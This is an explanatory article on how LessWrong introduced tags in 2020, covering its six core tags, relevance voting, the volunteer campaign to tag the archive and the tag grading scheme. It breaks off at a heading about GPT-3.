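# The LessWrong tagging system and the merger of the old wiki into it

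## Why LessWrong introduced tags in 2020

LessWrong is a community blog and forum about reasoning and decision-making, and much of its writing is about artificial intelligence. In 2020 the team that runs the site introduced tags, which are topic labels that users attach to posts. Each tag has its own page, with a description of the topic and a list of the posts with that tag. Later that year the team moved the site's separate wiki into those pages, and the combined pages became known as wiki-tags.

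### The site before tags

According to the history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky were the main contributors to a group blog called Overcoming Bias from November 2006. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early March 2009, with the essays from that blog as its first content. Many established writers later left for their own blogs and social media. In 2017 a small team led by Oliver Habryka began to rebuild the site and its software as LessWrong 2.0. The new site entered open beta on 20 September 2017, according to the EA Forum's references.

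Most people on LessWrong write under screen names. Habryka, whose profile lists him as project lead of LessWrong 2.0, uses his surname. Ruby, who wrote most of the team's tagging announcements, is Ruben Bloom. His edits appear under that name on the Alignment Forum, the team's companion site for AI safety research. Raemon is a developer who had worked on the new site since 2017.

Karma is the score that posts and comments gain or lose through readers' votes. A user's karma is the sum of the karma on everything they have written, and it sets the strength of their own votes. According to the Alignment Forum, an ordinary vote counts for one point from someone with no karma and two from someone with 1,000. Ruby explains in *LessWrong FAQ* that votes are weighted because people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than people who signed up yesterday.

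The first LessWrong already had a wiki and a limited form of tagging. The wiki was a separate site that ran on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Yudkowsky proposed using it for concepts as early as 22 April 2009, according to the dated list of posts in LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging*. Users also tagged posts on the old site, for instance to index its recurring open threads. One of the developers of LessWrong 2.0 later judged most of the tagging work wasted, because readers had no good way to filter by tag.

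That developer built a new tagging system in the early days of LessWrong 2.0, but the team shelved it. The site was getting no more than about three new posts a day, and a reader could look at all of them in the time it took to set a filter. The team also wanted a clearer idea of what people would use tags for before it added another button to the page. This reasoning was sound for new posts but did not address the archive, which by 2020 held more than ten years of writing.

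### Posts that nobody built on

In *[Site Meta] Feature Update* (2020), Ruby argued that LessWrong could not serve its goal of intellectual progress on important problems as a "news site", where people read a post when it appears and have forgotten it a week later. The front page contributed to posts being forgotten because its main list, Latest Posts, weighs karma against age using the formula of the technology forum Hacker News. A well-liked post stays up longer, but every post eventually sinks.

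The concern went back to the founding of LessWrong 2.0. Anna Salamon, a writer in the same community, had argued that people who want to solve hard problems together need a single conversation, where they can reply to one another and rely on established arguments. This was one of Habryka's reasons for rebuilding the site. In *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* (2020), Ruby extended the argument to conversation over time.

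Ruby argued that major breakthroughs build on earlier ones. Francis Bacon, for example, developed the scientific method within a tradition that included Aristotle, Robert Grosseteste and Roger Bacon. Ruby called this passing of knowledge between thinkers, over decades or centuries, a "sustained conversation". Such a conversation needs a medium that lets people find each other, reply and catch up on what came before. LessWrong was a good medium for discussing the current week's posts, because posts on the front page were easy to find and anyone who commented on them could expect replies.

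LessWrong did much less to help readers find older posts. Ruby's example was anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist as observers. LessWrong had 81 posts on the subject from the previous 11 years, some of them very good in Ruby's opinion, but none from the last four months. Someone who became interested in anthropics in July 2020 would have seen no sign of them on the front page. "We're trying to build a goddamn edifice here", Ruby wrote. A tag page would put all 81 posts in one place, and an author could expect interested readers to find a new one months or years after it appeared.

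Ruby drew a historical comparison with the Royal Society, whose meetings and journal gave European scientists a new medium in the 17th and 18th centuries. More than half of the scientists who made major discoveries in the 150 years after its founding were members. Ruby conceded that "causality is hard to prove in this case", and the figure would be much the same if the society had simply elected people who were making discoveries anyway. The case for tags does not depend on this comparison, only on the more modest premise that people cannot build on work they do not find.

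The announcements don't measure how badly readers were failing to find old work, and the team had little data to draw on. In *LW Team Updates* (2019), published that December, it described its tracking of what people did on the site as sorely lacking until then. The available evidence comes from comments under the open call. The most viewed post of the previous 90 days had a karma of four, and it tended to return to the top every few months, when American college applications were due. Another post that was among the most viewed for a while was a draft on the effects of religion with a karma of minus four. So people did read old posts, presumably by way of search engines, but the posts they found were not the ones the community thought well of. This still supports introducing tags, though for a somewhat different reason than posts being "forgotten after a week".

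Tags also provide only half of what Ruby described as a conversation. They help a reader find an old post, but they do not make anyone reply to the reader's comment on it. The team knew this, and in April 2020 it was considering giving major tags their own discussion sections or open threads. The more immediate uses on Ruby's list were to lead readers from one good post to others on its topic, to bring researchers up to date on a line of work, and to let people choose what appeared on their front page. Subscriptions to single topics were planned for later.

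### From one tag to an open call

On 14 November 2019 Ruby asked to interview users about how they looked for things on other sites. One reply came from a volunteer "tag wrangler", who helped organise tags on the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own. The volunteer thought the site's tagging system was the best on the internet for readers, but said that this quality involved trade-offs and did not expect LessWrong to be able to copy it. By 5 December the team had a prototype but had not yet worked out how tags should relate to wikis. The team thought it might release something in the first quarter of 2020.

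By mid-March 2020, half of all new posts were about Covid-19, so the team rushed out the unfinished tagging feature with a single tag, Coronavirus. Raemon announced it on 21 March, after about a week of gradual release. Readers could click a gear icon beside Latest Posts to hide either everything with the tag or everything without it. The home page also gained a section for the top three posts from the tag's page, because the team wanted to keep several long-running threads in view at once. Only administrators could attach the tag, but any user could vote on how relevant it was to a post. The tag's page still exists, now as LessWrong's *Covid-19* (2020).

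LessWrong now had a use for filters, which it had lacked when it got three posts a day. The first tag helped readers avoid a subject at least as much as explore it, a purpose that had little to do with sustaining conversations over decades.

General tags followed on 22 April as an experiment. Any user could attach an existing tag to any post, and readers could choose to see more or less of a topic instead of only switching it on or off. Only moderators could create tags, and they were still working out what made a good one. In *[Site Meta] Quick Guide to Tagging*, the team gave economics as an example of a good tag, because people might want to seek out or avoid posts about it, and "posts starting with the letter D" as an example of a bad one. Ruby also warned early taggers that the team might later delete a tag, along with the work they had put into it.

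Users proposed tags at once. One listed more than a dozen posts and topics for a tag on investing, and the team created it in the same thread. Another commenter worried that the system was already too open and suggested requiring perhaps 10 karma to tag, since people who did not know the community would tag badly. On 9 July, Habryka instead opened tag creation to every registered user, at first for "at least a few weeks", alongside a new front page that displayed the core tags prominently. Users were to create a tag whenever they thought one was missing, and the team would prune, merge and organise the results. Habryka hoped to have good tags on most of the important old posts by the end of the month.

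Two days later, on 11 July, Ruby posted a clarification that tagging activity is public, which some users may not have expected. LessWrong keeps votes on posts and comments private because people vote honestly only if they don't fear scrutiny. But Ruby saw applying a tag, or voting on its relevance, as creating content for the community, much like writing a post, and thought other users should be able to see who did it. They could then give credit, catch vandalism and discuss which tags belong where. Ruby also had the wiki in mind, since a wiki has to link each edit to an account. Some people had already been tagging for weeks, so Ruby apologised for the late notice and offered to keep their earlier activity private on request.

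On 28 July, a little over four months after the Coronavirus tag, Ruby published a long FAQ on tagging and then the open call. The team thought the idea had been tested enough and asked the community to help tag the whole archive.

### The six core tags

Most tags cover a narrow topic, but on the day of the experimental release, *The Core Tags* (Ruby, 2020) also divided the site's subjects among six very broad ones. These served mainly as filters. The Latest Posts settings listed them by default, and moderators committed to deciding which of the six applied to each post on the site, so that a reader who hid one could rely on the result. The six were meant to overlap in only a small share of cases.

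The definitions below condense those in LessWrong's *Tag Index [Beta]*, an early directory of tags. The later names and post counts come from the LessWrong list of concepts as of August 2026.

| Name in April 2020 | Subject | Name in August 2026 | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Thinking in ways that lead to true beliefs and good decisions | Rationality | 5,966 |
| AI Alignment | Effects of advanced AI on the world, and how to make them good | AI | 20,017 |
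| World Modeling | How the world works: science, mathematics, history, engineering | World Modeling | 8,043 |
| World Optimization | Making the world better, and working out what "better" is | World Optimization | 4,072 |
| Practical | Advice that readers can act on | Practical | 4,742 |
| Community | People and groups on LessWrong and around it | Community | 2,881 |

Five of the six core tags have kept their names, and the sixth changed from "AI Alignment" to "AI". The older name was already in use on 7 April, when Ruby (2020), in *Core Tag Examples [temporary]*, collected sample posts for it. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and the new name also covers the many posts about AI that are not about alignment. The early directory shows the change half made, with "AI" as a heading and "AI Alignment" still in the text further down. The 2026 list has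 a seventh core tag, Site Meta, for posts about the website itself, which Ruby had mentioned beside the six in April 2020 as "not strictly a core tag".

The boundaries between the six categories needed explaining. Rationality and Practical both cover ways to do better, but Rationality is for doing better by thinking better, so a post about sleeping well belongs under Practical. A post under AI also belongs under Rationality if it would interest readers who don't care how artificial minds are designed. World Modeling was the hardest to limit, because nearly every post on LessWrong contains some model of the world. Ruby reserved it for posts driven by broad curiosity, with "How does it work?" as the main question, and admitted that it was in effect a catch-all for posts that didn't fit the other five. "Science" would have been a plainer name, but it would have excluded history.

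World Optimization covers subjects that bear directly on improving the world. These include charitable causes and models of how incentives work inside large institutions, though such models could equally count as models of the world. The tag differs from Practical mostly in scale. Ruby was unhappy with the name because it doesn't indicate whether improving one's own life counts. One commenter questioned the word "world" in both World Modeling and World Optimization, arguing that a post on understanding social equilibria and a post on changing them would get different tags, although a reader interested in equilibria would want both. The team kept the names. In January 2023, in *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*, it still assigned improvements "at scale" to World Optimization and improvements to one's own life to Practical.

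In the comments on *The Core Tags*, a user raised a more basic objection, asking why epistemic and instrumental rationality were not core tags. LessWrong writers commonly distinguish epistemic rationality, which aims at true beliefs, from instrumental rationality, which aims at achieving one's goals. Habryka replied that epistemic rationality was a reasonable category with fuzzy edges, and that much of Yudkowsky's writing on motivation, on working out what one cares about, fits neither. Instrumental rationality hardly seemed a category to him, because it would include anything useful, such as learning mathematics to get a job, exercising to live longer or organising a meetup to make friends. Another participant reported that the team had tried the distinction on sample posts and found too many that did not fit well. This participant suggested counting a post as epistemic if it has the Rationality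 tag but neither Practical nor a narrower tag called Motivations.

Habryka was open to an epistemic tag outside the core set, but hesitated because of the work involved. Filtering by a tag works only if someone checks whether the tag applies to each new post. Moderators could do this for six broad tags, but fifty tags that might each apply to a large share of posts would require fifty decisions per new post.

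## How to apply, rank and create a tag

Moderators decide which posts get the six core tags. Users decide where every other tag applies by voting on how well it fits a post.

### Voting on relevance

In April 2020 an "Add Tag" button appeared between each post and its comments, and clicking it opened a search box for existing tags. Users could also add posts from a tag's page, and that summer the team let them tag a post from a menu beside it in any list. *[Site Meta] Quick Guide to Tagging* (2020) advised people to read a tag's description and look at a few posts that already had it before applying it.

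Each pairing of a tag with a post has a relevance score, separate from the post's karma. Applying a tag is an upvote on its relevance to that post, and removing it is a downvote. A vote can be ordinary or strong, and its strength depends on the voter's karma, just as with votes on posts. The relevance score R is the sum of all the votes:

R = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

Each v is one user's vote, positive for an upvote and negative for a downvote. The post has the tag as long as R is above zero, and the tag page lists posts from highest R to lowest by default.

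The score combines how much the post is about the topic with how good an example of the topic it is. Under the "bucket errors" tag (a term for mixing up separate questions in one's head), the best explanation of the idea should score high, and a post that uses it in passing should score low. The team wanted a tag page to be a curated list, so it told taggers not to bother with weak posts that were technically on the topic, and almost never to tag event announcements.

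The table below is an illustration with invented vote strengths.

| Step | Vote | R afterwards | What readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana applies the tag | +2 | 2 | The post has the tag |
| Ben upvotes its relevance | +1 | 3 | The post may move up the tag page |
| Chloe casts a strong downvote | −5 | −2 | The tag disappears from the post |
| Dev applies the tag again | +1 | −1 | Nothing changes |

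Dev's vote still counts, and another upvote of strength 2 would bring the tag back with a score of 1. But Dev could not have known this at first, because the site gave no notice when a vote left a tag below zero. A tagger who reported the problem in *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* thought it looked like a bug or a lost connection. Users who knew about the page of recent tagging activity could look up their vote there, and a developer promised a fix.

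A user who applies a tag sees a "Remove Tag" button until someone else votes on the tag. After that, the user can only vote against the tag, which removes it if the downvote is at least as strong as the current score.

The LessWrong team makes the final decision in disputes. It can override votes, for example when clarifying what a tag means or splitting one tag into two, and it decides which tags exist and how to describe them. In 2020 it said it might later share these powers with moderators, or build other ways to settle disputes if people used tags heavily.

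A post can have any number of tags. One author asked about this in *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread* (2020), where users discussed individual tags, because "piling relevant tags" onto posts looked like an easy way to get more readers. Multicore, one of the most active volunteers, put one to three tags on most posts and five or more on some. Multicore applied a tag if someone exploring it would be likely to find the post relevant.

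### The multiple-choice alternative

The day after general tags launched, Raemon asked readers to compare summed votes with another system in *Tag Relevance Systems (Feedback Requested)* (2020). Both were meant to improve on sorting by karma alone. Karma would, for example, put "Meditations on Moloch", a popular essay that touches on economics, at the top of an economics page, although other posts are much more about economics.

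In Raemon's alternative, each voter would place a post in one of five categories of relevance to the tag. The median vote, weighted by the voters' karma, would decide the category. The tag page would list posts of "Top" relevance first, then "High", "Medium" and "Low", and sort each category by the posts' karma.

The main advantage was that one person could put a whole list in order. With summed votes, a lone tagger can only choose between an ordinary and a strong upvote, so a post that barely fits ends up level with posts that fit well. Raemon also reported often voting on whether a post's current score seemed too high or too low, rather than on how relevant the post was. Such a vote might need revisiting after others had voted. Raemon expected at least half of all tag pages to attract few voters, and thought the posts on those pages would then be in a worse order than if they were sorted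 by karma.

Summed votes could use existing code, and users already understood karma. The alternative would have taken about a week to build. One commenter found the existing system surprisingly intuitive, and another wanted to try it for a year.

Multicore added three objections in August 2020:

- **Strategic voting.** Suppose a voter thinks that two posts both deserve "Top", but prefers the one with 50 karma to the one with 150. The voter can get the preferred order by rating the more popular post "High", which is not an honest rating.
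- **Coarse steps.** A vote either does nothing or moves a post a long way, so nobody can make a small adjustment. Multicore granted that this might not be bad if karma should matter.
- **Vandalism.** One user could apply a tag to many unrelated posts and rate them all "Top".

The vandalism objection seems the most serious. When only one person has voted, the median is that person's vote, so weighting by karma gives no protection until someone else votes. If votes were summed, a vandal could still add posts to a tag, but those posts would rank below any that several people had upvoted. Multicore had no strong preference and admitted they might be rationalising the status quo.

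The team kept summed votes. Raemon's worry about too few votes looks justified on at least one page, LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*. After the first post, the next thirteen appear in descending order of karma, from 173 to 5, followed by a post with 92. One would expect this order if the thirteen posts had equal relevance scores and karma broke the tie. If so, the page already groups posts much as Raemon's categories would, although nobody chose the groups.

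### When to create a tag

Users create tags from the same menu that applies them. The team reviews every new tag, so they need not worry much about mistakes.

A topic should usually have about three good posts, preferably by at least two authors, before someone creates a tag for it. In the comments on *[Site Meta] Feature Update*, a user asked for an anatomy tag, mostly for their own posts, and a team member suggested collecting them in a sequence (an ordered series of posts) instead. The rule is not strict. One tagger created a tag for "epistemic spot checks", which test a book's claims against its sources, when a single author had written all the posts. The tagger thought the format would suit anyone and was considering writing such a post too.

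A tag can also be too broad. "Reductionistic models" would fit hundreds of posts on LessWrong, so it wouldn't help readers find anything. A commenter with experience of Skeptics, a Stack Exchange question-and-answer site, said that the site had banned the tag "health" for being too general. The user who had requested a health tag on LessWrong then withdrew the request. The team also discouraged tags of passing interest, and warned that it might reject tags on heated political topics even if LessWrong had posts about them.

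### Names and drift

Many people apply a tag after reading only its name, so a tag that its creator meant narrowly may come to be used broadly. In an early case, users applied "Biology" to posts involving any biological system, even if a biologist would have found nothing of interest in them. The name therefore has to convey most of the tag's meaning, even when the description is clear.

The team recommended naming a tag with the word most people would search for, such as "Emotions" rather than the more technical "Affect". The description can include other search terms. If a word is ambiguous, the name adds a qualifier in parentheses, as Wikipedia does, for example "Relationships (Interpersonal)". The main word comes first so that readers can find the tag in an alphabetical list.

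Qualifiers in tag names can also cause confusion. "Calibration (Probability)" covered how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. One tagger had a post about estimating how long tasks take and was unsure whether the tag applied because of the qualifier. They suggested explaining the term in the description instead. A team member wanted the explanation in the name because opening a description takes far more effort than skimming a list of names, and phones could not display the pop-up descriptions. Another participant preferred "Probability Calibration" as more natural English, noting that nobody would write "Induction (Solomonoff)".

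Users disagreed over whether the tag "Coalitional Instincts" should have a more familiar but less precise name. One tagger found the name too formal and proposed "Tribalism". The tag's creator objected that tribalism suggests attacking the other side, whereas coalitional instincts also include taking pride in a belief because outsiders find it outrageous. People who thought they understood "Tribalism" might vote to remove posts that belonged under the tag, while an unfamiliar name would at least make them read the description.

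One participant replied that people who remove posts from a tag are much more likely to have read its description than people who add them and, more importantly, that most readers never open a tag whose name means nothing to them. This participant's gut feeling was that the unfamiliar name cut visits to between a half and a fifth of what they would otherwise be. The creator gave way, and the page is now LessWrong's *Tribalism*. Its first sentence gives "Coalitional Instincts" as another name, and the old address still leads to it. The compromise helps people who search for either term, but it doesn't prevent the drift that worried the creator.

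The same tagger had proposed merging in "Blues and Greens", a tag named after the rival chariot-racing factions of Byzantium. LessWrong writers use the factions as an analogy for political sides. Another user wanted to keep the tag for posts that use the analogy, and it is still separate.

A second dispute was about the scope of the "Logical Induction" tag. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that logic already settles, such as whether a particular distant digit of pi is odd. Logical induction is one method of assigning probabilities to such statements. In 2020 LessWrong had a tag only for logical induction, and people had also used it for posts about logical uncertainty in general. The site gives a renamed tag a new address and redirects the old one, but one user who considered renaming the tag thought it would keep its old address. The user also wanted both tags to exist, so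 they created "Logical Uncertainty" and applied it to every post tagged "Logical Induction".

Removing the unsuitable posts from "Logical Induction" was harder, because the user's downvotes did not outweigh the earlier votes. A team member first misunderstood the plan and suggested deleting the tag, then offered to add their own votes. Both tags still exist, and "Logical Uncertainty" has 65 posts. But "Logical Induction" still includes a 2012 post titled "Logical Uncertainty as Probability", so the clean-up was probably never finished. Splitting a tag by voting is slow because users have to vote on each post separately.

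For tags on similar topics, a team member recommended names that make the difference clear, descriptions that mention the other tags, and someone willing to monitor them. Because this takes continuing work, the team member leaned towards fewer, broader tags unless a distinction really mattered.

### Whether tags should form a hierarchy

In April 2020 a reader wanted to add the tag "AI Alignment" to "That Alien Message", a story by Yudkowsky that many people use to build intuition about powerful AI. The post already had the tag "AI Boxing (Containment)", which covers ways to keep an AI confined. The reader wondered whether that was enough, since boxing is part of alignment. It was not enough, because the story was missing from the AI Alignment page and nothing on the AI Boxing page linked the two topics.

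Another commenter suggested solving this with a formal hierarchy, in which a vote for a narrow tag, such as "Value Learning", would also count as a vote for "AI Alignment". This would save taggers a step and keep the broader tags' lists of posts complete. If the broader tag didn't fit a particular post, users could still downvote it.

A team member replied that most such relationships are only "almost hierarchical", and that forcing two tags to go together would cause problems when a post fits only one. A later example in the talk thread was a post by Scott Garrabrant on the prisoner's dilemma with costs to modelling. The post is related to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Embedded agency matters to AI safety, but the post has at best an indirect connection to AI risk.

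LessWrong did not adopt a formal tag hierarchy, so each tag needs its own votes, and descriptions link to related tags. This mainly affects broad tags, whose lists omit posts that were given only a narrower tag. Moderators make up for this on the core tags by tagging posts themselves, but tags of medium breadth don't get this help.

### Filters and the Concepts page

Tags appear as labels on each post. Hovering over a label shows the tag's description and the buttons for voting on relevance, and clicking it opens the tag page.

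Readers can also use tags to change their front page. From July 2020, besides hiding or requiring a tag, they could adjust the karma of all posts with that tag. An adjustment of +10 makes a post with 30 karma rank as if it had 40. Habryka's settings at the time were +10 for Rationality and World Modeling and −10 for Community.

In January 2023 the team made a +10 boost for the Rationality and World Modeling tags the default for everyone who had not chosen their own settings. Posts about AI had multiplied over the previous year, and according to *LW Filter Tags* the boost was a reminder that LessWrong is not defined by its interest in AI. One commenter predicted that such boosts would not be enough in the long run and wanted a separate forum for AI. A reply from the team's side agreed that boosts would not be enough but disagreed with creating a separate forum.

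New posts often went untagged for hours, so a reader who had filtered out the AI tag would still see new AI posts until they were tagged. The team therefore had a language model apply the core tags, under an account called TagWrong. It was difficult to extend this to narrower tags because there was too little training data. A missing tag can mean either that someone considered the tag and rejected it or that nobody considered it.

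The Concepts page groups tags by subject. Its forerunner, LessWrong's *Tag Index [Beta]*, arranged them under the core tags, with headings such as "Techniques & Skills" and "Failure Modes". Some tags appeared twice, such as "Goal Factoring", which was under both Rationality and Practical. In its July 2020 layout, the Concepts page had a compact table of tags above a long list of their descriptions, which users could edit on the page. This gave readers much of the benefit of a hierarchy without affecting any votes.

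People chose the tags in the table by hand, and normally added a new one only after it had several posts. In the page's edit history, an editor described a round of Christmas updates that added 26 AI tags, including "Deceptive Alignment" and "Shard Theory". The editor left out 22 others because they had few posts or little strategic importance, and one more because its name was too long. The editor also rearranged the tags to keep the AI section from stretching the screen. In 2025 the team redesigned the Concepts page, and tag pages once headed "Tags" now appear under "Wikitags". Some of these pages contain only wiki text, and users cannot apply them to posts.

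### Tags on the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum runs on the same code and database as LessWrong, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021). Everything members post on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, and members can promote suitable LessWrong posts to the Forum. The two sites also share tag pages. The *Logical Uncertainty* page has the same text on both, and the Forum includes the page on tribalism, which is not about AI. The edit histories match too, including the record of who applied a tag to which post. The main difference is in the names displayed. For example, the developer who appears as jimrandomh on LessWrong is Jim Babcock on the Forum.

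A tag's page lists different posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong lists all posts with the tag and marks Forum posts with the symbol Ω. Ten of the first fifteen posts under "Logical Uncertainty" have this symbol. The other five, including Yudkowsky's "Reflection in Probabilistic Logic", would not appear on the Forum's version of the page. The Forum also displays its own karma, counted separately from LessWrong's.

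LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum seem to share relevance votes, but the scores shown on the Forum don't fully explain which posts have a tag or how they are ranked. On the Forum's *Probability & Statistics* page, five of the first fifteen posts have a relevance of 0, which should have removed the tag, and a post with a score of 2 is listed below three posts with a score of 1. The Forum probably displays only its own members' votes, while the total from both sites determines which posts have the tag and their order.

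Tags cannot filter LessWrong to show only Forum posts. A reader asked how to do this in *Is there a way to filter on Lesswrong for all posts*, and one answer suggested filtering by the AI tag. That filter also includes posts by many people who cannot publish on the Forum, but the person who suggested it knew of no better one.

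## How volunteers tagged and graded the archive

In an open call on 28 July 2020, the team asked volunteers to tag about ten years of posts. It wanted a good tag for every important concept and the right tags on every post. Ruby later acknowledged that the team could not have done this alone.

### Tag-first and post-first

In *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread*, Ruby described two ways to work. "Tag-first" volunteers looked through the Concepts page for tags that were missing or had surprisingly few posts, then found posts to add. "Post-first" volunteers started from a post and looked for tags that fitted it, creating a new tag if the post belonged to a group that lacked one. Ruby expected people to alternate between the two. The tag-first method suits someone who knows a topic well, but only the post-first method can cover a whole archive, because tag-first volunteers won't look for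 posts on subjects they haven't thought of.

In *PSA: Tagging is Awesome*, Abram Demski (2020) recommended a simple version of the tag-first method. Readers who want a tag that doesn't exist create it, search LessWrong for the term and tag all the relevant results. If everyone did this, each new tag would start out with most of its posts. Demski noted that this method wouldn't work for the core tags, which cover too much of the site.

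For volunteers who picked a post first and then looked for tags to add, the team provided a list of untagged high-karma posts and a spreadsheet of high-karma posts that let users ignore the less informative core tags. Another spreadsheet, updated every five minutes, listed the most viewed posts. By default, it showed those with no tags besides core tags, since good tags on these posts would reach the most readers.

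Some posts were awkward to tag. "Diseased disciplines: the strange case of the inverted chart" depends on a surprise, and an accurate tag would have given it away. One user added it to "Information Cascades", which was relevant but didn't spoil anything. One volunteer tagged only a few of the old posts in the spreadsheet because they kept stopping to read them.

A progress bar on the front page showed how much of the archive had tags. Hovering over it displayed how many of the 4,735 posts with at least 25 karma were tagged. At one point a bug made the count go down as people worked, and the team fixed it. Near the end, a participant who wanted to fill the bar that week organised a Zoom session to tag the remaining posts together. The last post tagged was "Think Before You Speak (And Signal It)".

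Ruby announced the result on 22 August, about three weeks later than Habryka had hoped to have good tags on the important old posts. A few days later, 8,022 posts had a total of 15,440 tags, or about 1.9 per post.

### What "100%" meant

The progress bar counted a post as done once it had a single tag, even a core tag. When the bar was full, posts in the target could still be missing other tags they should have had, and users might not have voted on how relevant the existing tags were.

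Volunteers tagged 8,022 posts, about 3,300 more than the original target of 4,735. Each of the additional posts had at least one tag, so the posts in the target had at most about 12,150 tags in total, an average of about 2.6 each. That is consistent with Ruby's statement that most of them had several tags, but some of those were core tags, which give little information about a post's topic.

One tagger pointed out that counting this way removed a post from the list of untagged posts once it had one tag, and that probably nobody would come back to add the others. This tagger felt obliged to look through every existing tag for each post, which took a long time because the menu did not group tags by subject.

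The list of untagged posts also influenced decisions about fiction. In *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread*, a volunteer called Gyrodiot offered to apply the "Fiction" tag to every chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky with more than 100 chapters. A team member preferred to tag only the first chapter of any serial, so Gyrodiot removed the tag from the later chapters of two other stories. Those chapters then appeared at the top of the list of untagged posts. The participants discussed hiding them with special tags but eventually decided to tag every chapter, and Gyrodiot did so for all three works. The team member had argued that tags added little to a novel whose chapters already linked to each other, so the main benefit seems to have been keeping the chapters off the list.

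The 25-karma threshold was harder for old posts to reach than for new ones. On the old site every upvote was worth one point, so a post needed at least 25 upvotes to qualify. By 2020 an ordinary upvote from most long-standing users was worth two points, and strong votes raised the average to three or four. At that rate a new post could reach 25 karma with seven to nine upvotes. The team intended to recalculate the old votes but hadn't yet done so.

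During the campaign, Raemon proposed raising the threshold to 35 or 40. Raemon would have preferred about 50 for recent posts, and did not want volunteers to feel obliged to tag mediocre ones when they could be improving descriptions or sorting out duplicate tags. A higher threshold alone would have excluded even more old posts, so Raemon also planned to strongly upvote those that deserved to be above it.

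Raemon dropped the idea, partly because it "felt kinda lame" to change the bar after people had started, and partly because it had turned out to be fairly easy to give every remaining post at least a core tag. Tagging them this way was a practical way to finish, but it made the last part of the bar less informative than the rest.

### Writing descriptions

Tag descriptions lagged behind the tagging. During the campaign, a team member noted that few tags had good explanations and wanted a separate effort to write them. In August, the team discussed adding a second progress indicator to track the work of giving every tag a decent basic description, but thought volunteers probably deserved a break first.

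The team advised volunteers to write a tag description even if it might be wrong. Yoav Ravid, who created several tags in the first days, added one for category theory, a branch of mathematics, despite knowing very little about it. Another user, adamShimi, objected that the description was uninformative and dismissive of a field with almost 70 years of work behind it. Ravid agreed and invited adamShimi to rewrite it, which adamShimi did. Team members supported both of them, and one stated the general rule as "better a description than no description". The rule worked here because someone who knew the subject happened to read the page, which is less likely for an obscure tag.

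Tag descriptions could also point to material outside the list of posts. LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ* recommended linking to relevant references with a paragraph on why each one mattered, though a bare link was better than nothing. Some taggers listed related sequences in the description because users could not tag a whole sequence. For the "Intuition" tag, someone had copied text from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's licence requires more than attribution, so a team member added a licensing notice to the page.

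### Tag grades

The team introduced grades to help readers find the best tags and volunteers find tags that needed work. LessWrong lists six properties of a great tag, from most to least important:

1. It covers a valuable topic on which LessWrong has or should have a lot of content, and it complements neighbouring tags without duplicating them.
2. Its name conveys the topic accurately in a few words.
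3. Its list includes high-quality posts and almost all the relevant ones, and users have voted the best to the top.
4. Its description explains the topic clearly and engagingly. The best descriptions also break the subject down, as a wiki article would.
5. The description relates the topic to neighbouring tags and makes clear which posts belong where.
6. The description recommends reading, such as introductions, landmark posts and outside sources.

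Every tag started as a Stub, and only moderators could change its grade. The examples in the table date from July 2020, except "Impact Measures", which appears in the scheme's revision history on LessWrong.

| Grade | Main criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A-Class | Has all six properties; the best place to start learning about the topic | Impact Measures (ways to limit an AI system's side effects) |
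| B-Class | Clear name, great explanation and great posts, but lacks context, reading guidance or top-quality writing | Postmortems & Retrospectives |
| C-Class | Basic but adequate description and 5–10 decent posts | Conservation of Expected Evidence (the rule that nobody can expect evidence to shift their beliefs in a particular direction) |
| Stub | Lacks a decent description or a handful of good posts | Alief (a gut-level attitude that can contradict a person's beliefs) |
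| Flagged | Has a serious problem, such as duplicating another tag or covering an unsuitable topic | 2020 Election |

The criteria allowed exceptions. A tag on an important concept could be C-Class or even B-Class with only a few posts if few had been written about it. One with a very strong list of posts could be C-Class before it had a good description. A tag could also drop back to Stub if people had added too many posts with no clear connection to each other.

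*The LessWrong Tag Grading Scheme* (Ruby, 2021) describes another version of the scheme, with an additional grade, Featured, for the few A-Class tags that could serve as models. The post is dated 17 May 2021, but its text is almost certainly older than the version without Featured. It describes the system as of 22 July 2020, when moderators were to type grades into descriptions in the form "Tag Status: B-Class" and lists of tags by grade were still "coming soon". In the version without Featured, the grade is an icon under the tag's title, and readers can filter the Concepts page by it. The open call also linked to a spreadsheet of tags sorted by grade. The team probably dropped the Featured grade in the summer of 2020, and someone probably published the old draft in 2021.

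The names of the grades had appeared earlier on Arbital, a site for explanations that Yudkowsky helped found, which graded pages as Stub, C-Class, B-Class, A-Class or Featured. Trusted editors could give a page a C, subject moderators could give it a B or an A, and only the Arbital team could feature it. Wikipedia uses similar names, and its content assessment page explains that each grade represents the work an article needs to reach the next one.

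LessWrong's scheme was less clear about whether a grade measured quality or remaining work. A tagger called brook rewrote the description of "Heuristics and Biases" and thought the page was probably A-Class. Ruby disagreed, arguing that a topic so central to LessWrong needed an especially good page, and wanted to withhold an A until the page needed no more work. Ruby suggested quoting Yudkowsky's essays, guiding readers through the main posts and adding a table of individual biases.

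After another revision, brook asked whether the grade was really a "neglected-o-meter", a measure of the gap between a page and what it ideally should be. An important topic would then have to meet a higher standard than a minor one. brook thought this might be more useful than an absolute measure of quality, but pointed out that the written criteria implied almost the opposite.

Ruby accepted the term and explained that grades were meant to identify pages that needed work and suggest standard ways to improve them. But Ruby also wanted grades to reflect absolute quality, so that readers could filter for the best pages, and had not realised that the standard for an A would differ between major and obscure topics. These aims conflict because a reader who filters for A-Class pages would miss a good page on a central topic if the team still hoped to improve it, and might find a less thorough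 page on an obscure one. Separate labels for quality and priority would have avoided the problem.

Grades also depended on how one person, Ruby, reacted to a page. brook proposed a B for "Evolution", but Ruby kept "bouncing off" the page and gave it a C for the time being. Another tagger's page on effective altruism got an A straight away. Ruby admitted assigning grades in an "almost teacher-like way", invited people to disagree, and hoped to let more moderators grade tags later.

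### Leaving it to GPT-3

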